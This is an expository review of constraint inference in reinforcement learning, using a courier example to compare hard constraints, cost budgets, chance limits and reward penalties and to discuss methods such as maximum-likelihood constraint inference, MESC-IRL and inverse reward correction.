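# Soft constraints, cost budgets and imperfect demonstrators in constraint inference

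## What constraint inference takes for granted about the demonstrator

Constraint inference is the task of working out from a record of someone's behavior which limits they were respecting. The demonstrator is the person or computer program whose recorded behavior serves as data. Researchers in machine learning and robotics also call the task inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or inverse constraint learning. The task is useful because many rules are easy to follow but hard to write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a highway. Drivers can leave a smaller gap when traffic is slow and dense, but they need a larger one when it is fast or the weather is bad. Any single minimum distance programmed into a self-driving car would be wrong some of the time, whereas recorded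 human drivers already keep roughly suitable gaps.

Constraint inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer looks for a reward that would make the recorded behavior the best choice. In constraint inference, the observer usually already knows the reward and looks for the ways of getting more of it that the demonstrator could not or would not use. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) makes this distinction.

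### Decision processes, with and without a constraint

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and its reward r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later steps discounted by a factor γ. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected reward.

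The reward in such a model is often too generic for the case at hand. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a model of cars in general, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may have a legal limit of 100 km/h and an engine that can't manage more than 4 m/s². The generic model is the nominal one, and its reward, such as getting there quickly, is the nominal reward, which is what the demonstrator pursues apart from the unknown constraint. The word "constraint" here covers both the law and the weak engine, since both keep the same kind of entry out of the data.

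To state the constraint formally, one adds a cost function c(s, a) ≥ 0 and a budget d. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take this constrained Markov decision process from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The demonstrator's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(\tau)] \le d,$$

where c(τ) adds up the cost along a trajectory as r(τ) adds up the reward. If d is zero, no trajectory that incurs any cost may ever occur, because costs cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out. That is a hard constraint. A positive budget tolerates some violation and makes the constraint soft. Anwar and colleagues, like Scobee and Sastry before them, keep to the hard case, where the constraint is simply a set C of forbidden state-action pairs.

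A courier will serve as the example. Every day she drives from the same depot to the same address, and she has three routes.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the pedestrian square | 10 | 1 |
| Ring road | 6 | 0 |
| Back lane | 4 | 0 |

Anyone with a map and a watch can work out the rewards. The observer doesn't know the costs, having never heard of the rule that vehicles may not enter the square. With a cost budget of zero, the courier's best allowed route is the ring road. The observer sees her take it day after day and wonders why she gives up 4 points of reward each time.

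### From behavior back to the rule

The inverse problem is to find the constraint that explains a set of demonstrations, given the nominal reward. The simplest form of the inference uses only logic. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if a demonstration is safe and optimal, then every trajectory that would have done better must break some unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have chosen it. The square would have done better than the ring road, so something must forbid it. We can't tell whether the back lane is also forbidden, because the demonstrator had no reason to choose a worse route.

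Scobee and Sastry replaced the logic with probabilities. They took over the maximum-entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a demonstrator picks better trajectories more often without always picking the best. For a candidate set C of forbidden pairs,

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ avoids } C]}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ avoiding } C} e^{\beta r(\tau')}.$$

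An allowed trajectory has weight exp(β times its reward), a forbidden one has probability zero, and Z(C) makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0 all allowed trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing one with the highest reward approaches one. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the scale of the reward and drop it from the notation. The formula is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome, as in the courier's three routes.

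The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its trajectories, and the observer chooses the C that makes this product largest. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the observer can raise the product only by making Z(C) smaller, which means forbidding trajectories with high reward. The best C therefore forbids the trajectories that together would have been most probable for an unconstrained demonstrator, while still allowing every demonstration.

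For the courier, take β = 1. The weights are e¹⁰, e⁶ and e⁴, which give these probabilities:

| Route | Nothing forbidden | Square forbidden | Square and back lane forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 0.980 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring road | 0.018 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Back lane | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0 |

With no rule in place, a ring-road trip should happen on fewer than one day in fifty. Forbidding the square makes each such trip about 49 times as probable, while forbidding only the back lane would barely change the probability, so the square is clearly the one to forbid.

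A penalty attached to the square would explain the same trips as a rule against driving through it, but the two can lead to different behaviour when the rewards change. A two-route example from Liu and colleagues, adapted here, shows how. Suppose the observer infers a penalty of 5, which leaves the square worth 5 against the ring road's 6. If roadworks then cut the ring road's value to 4.5, a robot courier trained on the penalty drives through the square, while one trained on the rule stays on the ring road. If vehicles really are banned from the square, only the rule gives the right answer.

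### Why the smallest explanation

In the last column of the table, forbidding the back lane as well raises the probability of the data further, to one. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every set of state-action pairs is a permissible answer, the likelihood always favors forbidding everything that the demonstrations do not contain. Such a rule is useless because it would forbid the courier from driving down any street she hasn't already used.

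So methods look for the smallest constraint that explains the data. Some restrict the candidates to a library of plausible rules. Others penalize size, as in Liu and colleagues' version, where the observer maximizes the logarithm of the removed probability minus α times the number of forbidden items. In the courier example, any α above about 0.0025 is enough to keep the back lane from being forbidden. Anwar and colleagues work with continuous states, where forbidden items can't be counted. They train a neural network to estimate whether each state-action pair is allowed, and add a term that pushes its estimates towards "allowed" unless the data outweigh it.

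Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would barely reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted trajectories are from the demonstrated ones. When all the demonstrations take one route, this divergence is minus the logarithm of that route's probability. For the courier, it starts at 4.02, falls to 0.13 once the square is forbidden, and would fall to zero if the back lane were forbidden too. With a stopping threshold of 0.2, the method forbids only the square.

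That result depends on the settings. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, and at β = 1 this would have added the back lane to the inferred constraints, since forbidding it gains 0.127. At β = 2 the gain shrinks to 0.018, so the method stops at the square with either threshold. A courier with β = 1 who was allowed to use the back lane would do so about one day in eight. If she hasn't used it in twenty days, either she is more consistent than β = 1 allows for, or she isn't allowed to use it. We can't tell which from the ring-road trips alone.

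On a 9-by-9 grid with simulated demonstrators, Scobee and Sastry found that their method inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With under ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data closely even though many of its constraints were wrong. They also ran the method on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle but missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free cells as constraints.

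Inferring the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations misses any rule that the demonstrator had little reason to break. In the grid world the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but hardly anyone heading for the bottom-right corner would make that move, and the method didn't find the ban. The smallest constraint is therefore a lenient guess, and someone building a safe robot might prefer a strict one. Liu and colleagues describe work by David Lindner and co-workers that treats any behavior outside combinations of the demonstrated ones as unsafe. This requires no knowledge of the reward, but it limits the robot to mixtures of what the demonstrators did, which can be a very poor way to do a new task. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well, so the choice between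 the lenient and strict approaches can't be made from the data alone.

### Four assumptions about the demonstrator

Everything so far leans on the observer knowing the reward. That is a strong assumption, though it is about the observer's knowledge. Four others are about the demonstrator:

- she is optimal, or nearly so;
- she never breaks the rule;
- she is one person, or a group that acts as one;
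- she is indifferent to risk.

Constraint inference relies mainly on the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, so it treats passing up reward as a sign of a constraint. If the courier took the back lane every day out of habit, the method would conclude that both the square and the ring road were off limits. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that their own method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would learn some other constraint under which those demonstrations become optimal. The maximum-entropy model allows the courier an occasional poor choice, but it assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward, and a habit doesn't fit that pattern.

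Recent work also makes this assumption. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from trajectories that are optimal and obey the rule. Their method learns a model of how the world responds to actions, tries small changes to the demonstrated actions in that model, and treats the changes that would have brought more reward as examples of forbidden behavior. This is the same argument as in the square example, but with simulated detours instead of a map. Their proof that a higher-reward detour must break the rule requires the demonstration to be the best possible one overall. They don't expect this to hold exactly in practice, and use the criterion as a soft guide.

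One of their tests suggests that a departure from optimality can make the inferred constraint too strict. They knew the form of the rule and had to find only one number, the position of a wall, from a single demonstration. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, they recovered −2.98 against a true value of −3. For a four-legged one called BlockedAnt, they recovered −2.05, which rules out nearly a unit of ground that the true rule leaves open. They note that the BlockedAnt demonstrations also fit the mathematical conditions for optimality less well. They describe this as consistent with the error but did not test the link, and it is only one case.

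The model assumes that the demonstrator never breaks a rule. It allows the courier an occasional poor route, but a single trip through the square gives the correct rule probability zero. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future work. Their data met the requirement because someone had, in effect, already separated the successful runs from the failures, which is rarely the case for records of ordinary behavior.

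Constraint inference assumes a single demonstrator by using one reward, one β and one C throughout the product over trajectories. Real datasets combine trajectories from different people. Liu and colleagues mention highway recordings, where the drivers differ in skill and appetite for risk, and drive trucks, vans and cars. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists a homogeneous dataset and a fully known reward as the two restrictive assumptions of existing work that infers constraints. If a second courier has a permit for the square and the observer combines both couriers' trips, no single C is correct for the whole dataset.

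The assumption that the demonstrator is indifferent to risk is easier to overlook, because it is implicit in the expectations used to define the constrained decision process. Only average reward and average cost count there, so a route that yields 10 every day is equivalent to one that yields 20 on half the days and nothing on the rest. Suppose the square's reward of 10 is an average of the second kind, because on market days the crowd stops all movement. A courier who hates being late would then keep to the ring road even with no rule in force, and an observer who put a constant 10 in the table would mistakenly infer a ban from her trips.

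## Hard limits, cost budgets, chance limits and penalties

Suppose the courier drives through the pedestrian square on one day in four. Whether this violates a constraint depends on the kind of constraint. Researchers use the word for at least four different requirements, three of which may allow her trips.

### Four definitions

All four start from c(τ), the total cost of one run. A hard constraint allows no violation ever:

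$$\Pr_{\pi}[\,c(\tau) = 0\,] = 1.$$

A hard limit is equivalent to a cost budget of zero, even when the rule has a threshold above zero. Gaurav and colleagues, in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use the example "do not use more than 3 units of energy", which as a hard rule applies to every run. If the state includes the running total, we can write this rule as a zero budget by charging a cost of 1 when the total passes 3. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea more generally. If the agent keeps track of its remaining allowance, a limit on the total becomes a limit on each step.

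A cost budget applies to the average over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(\tau)] \le d.$$

The energy rule now limits average use to 3 units per run, so a run can use 5 if enough others use less than 3.

A chance limit caps the cost of each run but lets a small share of runs go over the cap:

$$\Pr_{\pi}[\,c(\tau) \le d\,] \ge p.$$

Here d is the cap for one run, and p is the share of runs that must stay under it. The version that Wachi and colleagues survey has d = 0: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state must stay below some small number. They note that this is hard to solve directly. One common substitute is a budget on the expected number of violations, which works because

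$$\Pr_{\pi}[\text{at least one violation}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{number of violations}].$$

A policy that keeps the expected number of violations at or below 0.1 also keeps the chance of any violation at or below 0.1, but the converse is false. For example, a policy that breaks the rule three times in one run out of ten, and never in the others, has a 10% chance of any violation but an expected 0.3 violations per run.

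A penalty sets no limit at all. It changes what the agent maximizes:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(\tau) - \lambda\, c(\tau)\,].$$

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses "soft constraint" to mean a constraint where each violation reduces the agent's reward in proportion to its gravity. Gaurav and colleagues use the same term for a cost budget, so a reader has to check which meaning a given paper uses.

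The scale of the cost function c is arbitrary for both budgets and penalties. Doubling both c and the budget d leaves the constraint unchanged, and doubling c while halving the penalty weight λ leaves the penalty unchanged. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix d in advance and learn only c.

### The courier's budget and the courier's penalty

Let q be the share of trips on which the courier takes the square. An optimal courier takes the ring road on all other trips, because the back lane has the same cost and a lower reward. Her expected reward is 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q, and her expected cost is q. With a budget of 0.25, she sets q to 0.25 and earns an average reward of 7. No single route achieves this, because always taking the ring road earns 6 and always taking the square exceeds the budget. A chance limit that requires zero cost on at least 75% of trips leads to the same behavior, since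 each trip costs either 0 or 1.

If she instead faces a penalty of λ for taking the square, the square is worth 10 − λ and the ring road is still worth 6. She never takes the square if λ is above 4, and always takes it if λ is below 4. At exactly 4 she is indifferent, so any mixture of the two is optimal, including the one-in-four mixture.

The number 4 is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget. To find it in general, we write the budget into the objective and charge λ for each unit of cost above it (and refund λ for each unit below):

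$$L(q, \lambda) = 6 + 4q - \lambda\,(q - 0.25).$$

For each λ, the courier picks the best q, which gives her 10 − 0.75λ when λ is at most 4 and 6 + 0.25λ when it is at least 4. This value is lowest at λ = 4, where it is 7.0, the same as her expected reward under the budget. The multiplier is also the rate at which her expected reward rises with the budget d, so raising d from 0.25 to 0.26 would add 0.04.

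The lowest point equals the best budgeted reward in constrained decision processes generally, even though the problem isn't convex. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that this fact may be of little help in finding the best policy. The best budgeted policy is always optimal at the right λ, but many other policies may be too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third region. Choosing at random between the allowed moves solves this. With a fixed weight on each region, the agent either stays in one of the first two regions forever or spends half its time in the third, which leaves too little for the other two. The exception is one setting of the weights, where every policy ties. They expect such ties to be widespread, because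 an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one often needs randomness.

Their remedy is to adjust λ while the agent acts. For the courier, λ rises by 0.75 after each trip through the square (her cost of 1, less the budget) and falls by 0.25 after each ring-road trip. If λ starts at 3.9, she takes the square, and λ rises to 4.65. Three ring-road trips bring it back to 3.9. She therefore takes the square every fourth day, though she never follows a one-in-four policy.

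If the courier were a perfect optimizer, a steady habit of taking the square on one trip in four would be good evidence for a budget, since a penalty would produce it only by coincidence. But a Boltzmann-rational courier doesn't switch abruptly at λ = 4. At β = 1, a penalty of about 4.97 leads her to take the square on a quarter of her trips and the ring road on most of the rest. The frequency of square trips then fits a budget and a penalty equally well.

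### After the rewards change

The two explanations come apart when the routes change in value, as a ban and a penalty did when roadworks slowed the ring road. Suppose that the observer has settled on a budget of 0.25 or a penalty of 4, and that the courier is again a perfect optimizer. The ring road then gets slower or faster:

| Ring road's reward | Square trips, budget of 0.25 | Multiplier of that budget | Square trips, penalty of 4 |
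| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 25% | 4 | any share |
| 7 | 25% | 3 | 0% |

A budget fixes the amount of violation and lets the implied penalty per violation change, while a fixed penalty lets the amount change. The Boltzmann-rational courier with a penalty of 4.97 is less extreme, but her share of square trips still rises from 25% to 43% when the ring road drops to 5, and falls to 12% when it rises to 7.

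*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar argument for explicit constraints in a setting where the reward is unknown. An agent can learn safety implicitly from a reward that penalizes unsafe behavior, but the reward transfers efficiently to new tasks only if safety is an explicit constraint. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey a difficulty with learning the penalized reward first and then converting it. Subtracting the known reward leaves λ times c, and separating the two requires the optimal multiplier. Finding that multiplier amounts to solving the original constrained problem.

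*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) records the cost so far in the state and subtracts reward on trajectories that violate the constraint. If the penalty λ is large enough, any optimal policy satisfies the budget, but it may not earn the most reward possible within that budget. At λ = 5, our courier satisfies a budget of 0.25 by never entering the square, and earns 6 when she could have earned 7 within the budget. Other settings of the penalty make the problem equivalent to one with a chance limit, or with a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst x% of cases.

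### Equal averages, different risks

Budgets and penalties both depend only on the expected cost. Suppose one courier incurs a cost of 3 on 10% of her trips, say by driving through the square at its most crowded, and another incurs a cost of 1 on 30% of hers. Both have an expected cost of 0.3 per trip, so they meet exactly the same budgets, and for any λ the expected penalty is 0.3λ for both.

A chance limit separates the two couriers, but which one passes depends on the cap. If at least 80% of trips must have no cost, the first courier passes with 90% and the second fails with 70%. If at least 95% of trips must cost no more than 2, the second passes and the first fails. So an observer who replaces a budget with a chance limit also has to decide whether frequent small violations are worse than rare big ones, and can't decide that from the expected cost. According to Wachi and colleagues,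 limits that must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward than limits on an average.

Another way to make a limit stricter is to change how the costs along a run combine. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the cost of a trajectory as

$$c(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau} \phi(s,a),$$

where φ(s, a) is the estimated probability that taking action a in state s is safe. They adapted this product form from Anwar and colleagues. One clearly unsafe step, with φ close to zero, drives the whole product to zero and the cost to 1, however safe the other steps were. With an added-up, discounted cost, the agent can recover from such a step. Say the discount factor is 0.99 and the only unsafe step comes at step 100. It adds just 0.37 to the discounted total, which passes under a budget of 0.5. In the product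 form the same run costs 1 and fails.

The product form is stricter than an added-up cost because it has no discount and its cost can't exceed 1, so any useful threshold lies below the cost of a single certain violation. A budget of 3 on an added-up cost leaves room for three violations per run. At the same threshold and without discounting, however, the sum of the per-step risks 1 − φ is stricter, since the product-form cost is never larger than that sum. The cap at 1 also has a drawback, because any violations after the first certain one add nothing to the cost.

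If every φ is either 0 or 1, the product-form cost is 1 for runs with a violation and 0 for the rest. Its average is then the probability of a violation, and a budget on that average is a chance limit. Real estimates of φ fall between 0 and 1, and small shortfalls from 1 add up over a run. If a network gives φ = 0.999 to each of 200 harmless steps, the run has a cost of 0.18. Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, but they train the policy with a very small positive budget because every trajectory would exceed a budget of exactly zero.

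### Emergencies, faulty sensors and bad luck

Glazier and colleagues begin by asking whether we should break the speed limit in an emergency. A hard limit forbids it. Suppose the courier carries urgent medicine one day in ten, and on those days the square is worth 30 and the ring road 6. With a penalty of 10, or any other between 4 and 24, she takes the square on exactly those days. With a budget of 0.25, she also takes it on the urgent days, because they yield the most reward per unit of cost, but she uses the remaining 0.15 to take it on one ordinary day in six. A budget of 0.1 would restrict her to the urgent days, but only while they stayed at one in ten. If emergencies became twice as common, she would have to ignore half of them, and if they stopped, she would use the budget for ordinary parcels.

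So of the three, a penalty handles emergencies best, but an agent will break any rule if keeping it costs more than the penalty. In the grid world Glazier and colleagues use in their experiments, a straight move costs 4 and a violation costs 50. Ignoring discounting, an agent there will make up to twelve extra moves to avoid one violation, but will break the rule to save thirteen. Some rules should not be traded off this way. The alternative is a hard rule with an exception, such as letting the courier enter the square without penalty on urgent days. An observer can learn the exception only if the data show which days were urgent. Otherwise she sees a courier who enters the square 10% of the time, which a budget of 0.1 seems to explain.

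Gaurav and colleagues give sensor noise as one reason for learning soft constraints. If the van's GPS wrongly places it in the square on 4% of ring-road trips, one such reading is enough to rule out the true ban under a hard constraint. The observer can allow for these errors with a budget of 0.04, but a robot courier that has an accurate GPS and maximizes reward under that budget will actually drive through the square one day in twenty-five.

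Random dynamics make a stronger case for soft limits. Gaurav and colleagues note that one can rarely reduce the probability of violation to zero in a random world. Suppose police diversions send the courier through the square on 5% of her ring-road trips and 1% of her back-lane trips, without changing the rewards. Then no policy satisfies a hard ban. A budget of 0.05 lets her take the ring road every day. With a budget of 0.03, she splits her trips equally between the two roads and earns 5 on average. The multiplier is 50, since switching a trip from the ring road to the back lane gives up 2 points of reward to avoid 0.04 of cost. No policy satisfies a budget below 0.01, so a method that keeps raising λ until she complies will raise it forever. Similarly, *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a separate multiplier for each state, which is finite for starting states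 from which the agent can meet the constraint and goes to infinity for the others, where the reward ceases to matter. In practice one can cap the multiplier at a large value.

Some researchers put the tolerance into the definition of a permitted action. In work by McPherson and co-workers that Liu and colleagues describe, an action is allowed if its chance of leading directly into a forbidden state is below a threshold for that state. If we treat each route as one action, a 2% threshold forbids the ring road and allows the back lane. Each action is still either allowed or forbidden, as with a hard constraint, but the tolerated risks accumulate over a long run. An agent that takes a hundred independent actions, each with a 2% risk, has about an 87% chance of entering a forbidden state at least once.

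## Learning soft constraints as penalties on the reward

An observer who assumes that the constraint is a penalty can learn it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that they already know part of the reward. Glazier and colleagues (2021) based MESC-IRL (maximum entropy inverse soft-constraint inverse reinforcement learning) on this idea. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) later added a test of whether the learned penalties carry over to a new map.

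### From trips to a penalty

MESC-IRL assumes that the demonstrator pursues the nominal reward minus a non-negative penalty, which Glazier and colleagues call the residual reward:

$$r_C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') - w\cdot\phi(s,a,s').$$

Here φ lists the features of one step from state s to state s′ by action a, and w holds the penalty for each feature. In the 9-by-9 grid world, φ has 92 entries: 81 for the cells, 8 for the directions of movement and 3 for the color of a cell (blue, green or none). So a penalty can apply to one particular cell, to moving in one direction, or to green cells wherever they are.

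The model of the demonstrator is maximum causal entropy. It resembles Scobee and Sastry's formula, but a penalty replaces the ban, and the probabilities of random events along the way enter as a factor:

$$P(\tau\mid w) \approx \frac{e^{\,r(\tau) - w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)} \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The observer looks for the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, per demonstration, is

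$$\mathbb{E}_{w}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\phi(\tau)],$$

which is how often the model expects each feature minus how often it occurs in the data. If the model expects a feature more often than the demonstrator meets it, the penalty on that feature goes up.

The courier at β = 1 drives through the square on one trip in four. If the square is the only feature and has no penalty, the model predicts that she crosses it on 98% of trips, so the gradient is 0.73. At a penalty of 4, the model still predicts 47%. The gradient reaches zero at 4.97, the penalty from the previous section. If she had driven through the square on one trip in a hundred, the fitted penalty would have been 8.47. Both fitted penalties are in the units of the route rewards, because the nominal reward stays fixed during the fit.

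If she never enters the square, the gradient is positive at every finite penalty, so no finite penalty fits best. A penalty of 10 already makes twenty trips without the square 96% likely, and raising it further can add at most 4 percentage points. We can therefore tell from the data that the penalty is large but not how large, and the fitted value depends on when the fitting stops.

For comparison with hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a step is forbidden:

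$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{penalty}-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

The scale σ is an average of the rewards' spread with and without the penalties. For the courier with the penalty of 4.97, σ is 1.86 and the square gets ζ = 0.84. A route with no penalty gets 0.27, which is a high minimum for a route there is no reason to think forbidden. Glazier and colleagues suggest that ζ can express confidence in a constraint, but it is better read as a rescaled penalty, because the formula doesn't include the number of demonstrations. Four days of data and four hundred days give the same 0.84 if the square's share is the same.

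### The grid-world tests

The grid comes from Scobee and Sastry. A straight move costs 4, a diagonal move costs 4√2 (about 5.7), a violation costs 50, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. In the non-deterministic version, 10% of actions fail and the agent makes a random move instead, so even a perfect planner sometimes lands on a penalized cell by accident.

Glazier and colleagues compared MESC-IRL with Scobee and Sastry's method on the latter's grid, with hard constraints and no action failures, using ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. They counted a state as forbidden when ζ was at least 0.6. In the 2021 paper, MESC-IRL did better than the older method with few demonstrations and about equally well with more. The 2022 paper describes the two as on par in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Raising the threshold above 0.7 reduced false constraints but fitted the demonstrations worse,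 because the method then missed real constraints. They chose 0.6 because it did best on this same test, although they also used the older method's best result in the comparison.

The soft-constraint tests used random grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six constrained cells, and a start and goal at least eight moves apart. A false positive was an unconstrained step whose ζ exceeded its true value by more than 0.2, a margin chosen because it minimized false positives. By this measure, MESC-IRL almost never added a constraint that wasn't there, even from small datasets. The 2021 paper also counted false negatives and found few. The 2022 paper drops that count, on the grounds that a constrained cell in a corner nobody visits doesn't affect the data.

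Every violation in these tests carried the same penalty, 50, so the tests support the claim that MESC-IRL finds penalized cells, but not that it can tell a mild rule from a serious one, which is the main attraction of a penalty. To test transfer, Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the colors and the constrained cells, and supplied 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 random grids, fitting that started from the old penalties converged faster and reached higher reward than fitting from scratch. But they describe no change to the step costs or the goal reward, so the test gives little evidence about how penalties work under new rewards.

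The 2021 paper also describes an agent that balances the goal against the learned constraints. The agent combines a policy that ignores the constraints with one that respects them, using a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory, in which attention switches between the two concerns while preferences build up. Across 100 random worlds, this agent took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than an agent that averaged the two policies. The paper describes such trade-offs as human-like, but the demonstrations came from a simulated optimal policy, and experiments with people were still only planned.

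### What a penalty gains and loses

When actions have deterministic outcomes, the log-likelihood above is concave in w, so any local maximum is also global and simple gradient ascent is enough. Scobee and Sastry instead had to search through sets of constraints one at a time. The penalty can also differ between features, and no trajectory has probability zero, so one stray trajectory can't rule out a constraint.

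That last property helps with the faulty GPS from the previous section, which wrongly places the van in the square on 4% of trips. The fitted penalty is 7.05, so the square is worth 2.95 and the ring road is worth 6. A robot courier that maximizes the penalized reward therefore never enters the square, whereas one with a budget of 0.04 would enter it on 4% of trips.

The penalty of 7.05 works as a ban only while the rewards stay near their old values. If the square's reward rose above 13.05, the same robot would drive through it every day. A ban or a budget would still hold, but most methods that learn one must solve three nested problems: choose a cost function, tune the multiplier λ for it, and train a policy against both.

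### When plain reward learning is enough

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that the three levels are one too many. They start from a formulation by Kim and co-workers:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\big],$$

where J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner's policy tries to do as well as it can under the penalized reward, while c and λ adjust to make the demonstrator look as good as possible beside it. The budget is missing from the formula because the demonstrator's own average cost takes its place.

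Because λ and c appear only as a product, scaling c has the same effect as scaling λ. This makes λ redundant if the class of candidate cost functions contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members (the paper calls such a class a convex cone). The problem then reduces to inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known. Another result is that when rewards and costs are linear in the same features, any solution to a suitable inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constraint problem.

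The condition rules out the common design used by Anwar and colleagues, a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Such a network can't represent a penalty of 4.97, so it still needs a multiplier. An unbounded output layer satisfies the condition but loses the compactness that Kim and co-workers need for their theoretical guarantees.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simplification on five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, where the rule is mostly a limit on the robot's horizontal position. They measured the share of episodes with a violation and the reward collected before the first one. Across the five robots, basic reward learning had a significantly lower violation rate than the standard constraint method on three of four summary statistics. Its reward was usually higher, but not always significantly. An improved version, whose most useful change was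 a squared penalty on any cost assigned to demonstrated steps, collected significantly more reward on all four. In a further test on HalfCheetah, where 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule, both methods ended with almost no violations, and reward learning's advantage in reward was significant only in the 20% case.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier. The two methods used different algorithms to train their policies, and the constraint method performed badly when Hugessen and colleagues tried it with their own algorithm. Results also varied a lot between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that reward learning can compete with constraint learning, but they don't claim that it is always better.

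### Samples, new rewards and new dynamics

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally define the simplified approach, which they call inverse reward correction. The learner looks for a correction Δr that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal for the reward r + Δr without any constraint. They compare this with finding a cost function that makes the policy optimal under a constraint.

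Their sample analysis lets the learner query any state and action, and receive a next state and an action by the demonstrator. To estimate the whole set of valid answers to accuracy ε, with S states, A actions and a largest reward of R, the number of samples needed is at most about

$$\frac{4\gamma^2R^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(correction)}, \qquad \frac{\gamma^2\kappa^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(constraint)}.$$

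The constant κ depends on the sizes of the rewards and costs. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7, the discount factor in the paper's grid worlds, and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The extra samples are used to check whether each action the demonstrator avoided would have earned more than what she did, a comparison that reward correction never makes explicitly. If an avoided action would have earned more, it must be forbidden. κ grows when the margins in this comparison are small. Both bounds are upper limits, so their ratio doesn't prove that constraint inference needs that many more samples.

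Reward correction does worse in a new environment. Yue and colleagues give the example of a grid two cells wide and five tall, with the start at the bottom left, a goal worth 10 at the top left, and a forbidden cell halfway up the left side. A correction of −3 on that cell is enough to explain why the demonstrator goes around it, since from the cell just below, going straight up is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4. They then raise the goal to 20 and make some cells slippery, and going straight up is worth 6.8 against 4.0 for the detour. The new goal reward would have been enough even without the slippery cells. For a goal worth G, the two options would then be worth 0.49G − 3 and 0.24G, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell once G exceeds about 12.

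A correction of −50 would explain the same demonstrations and hold until G reached about 200, so the failure depends partly on which valid correction the learner picks. For a hard rule, the learner could pick a huge penalty, which amounts to a ban. That doesn't work for a rule the demonstrator sometimes breaks, because the learner would then predict no violations.

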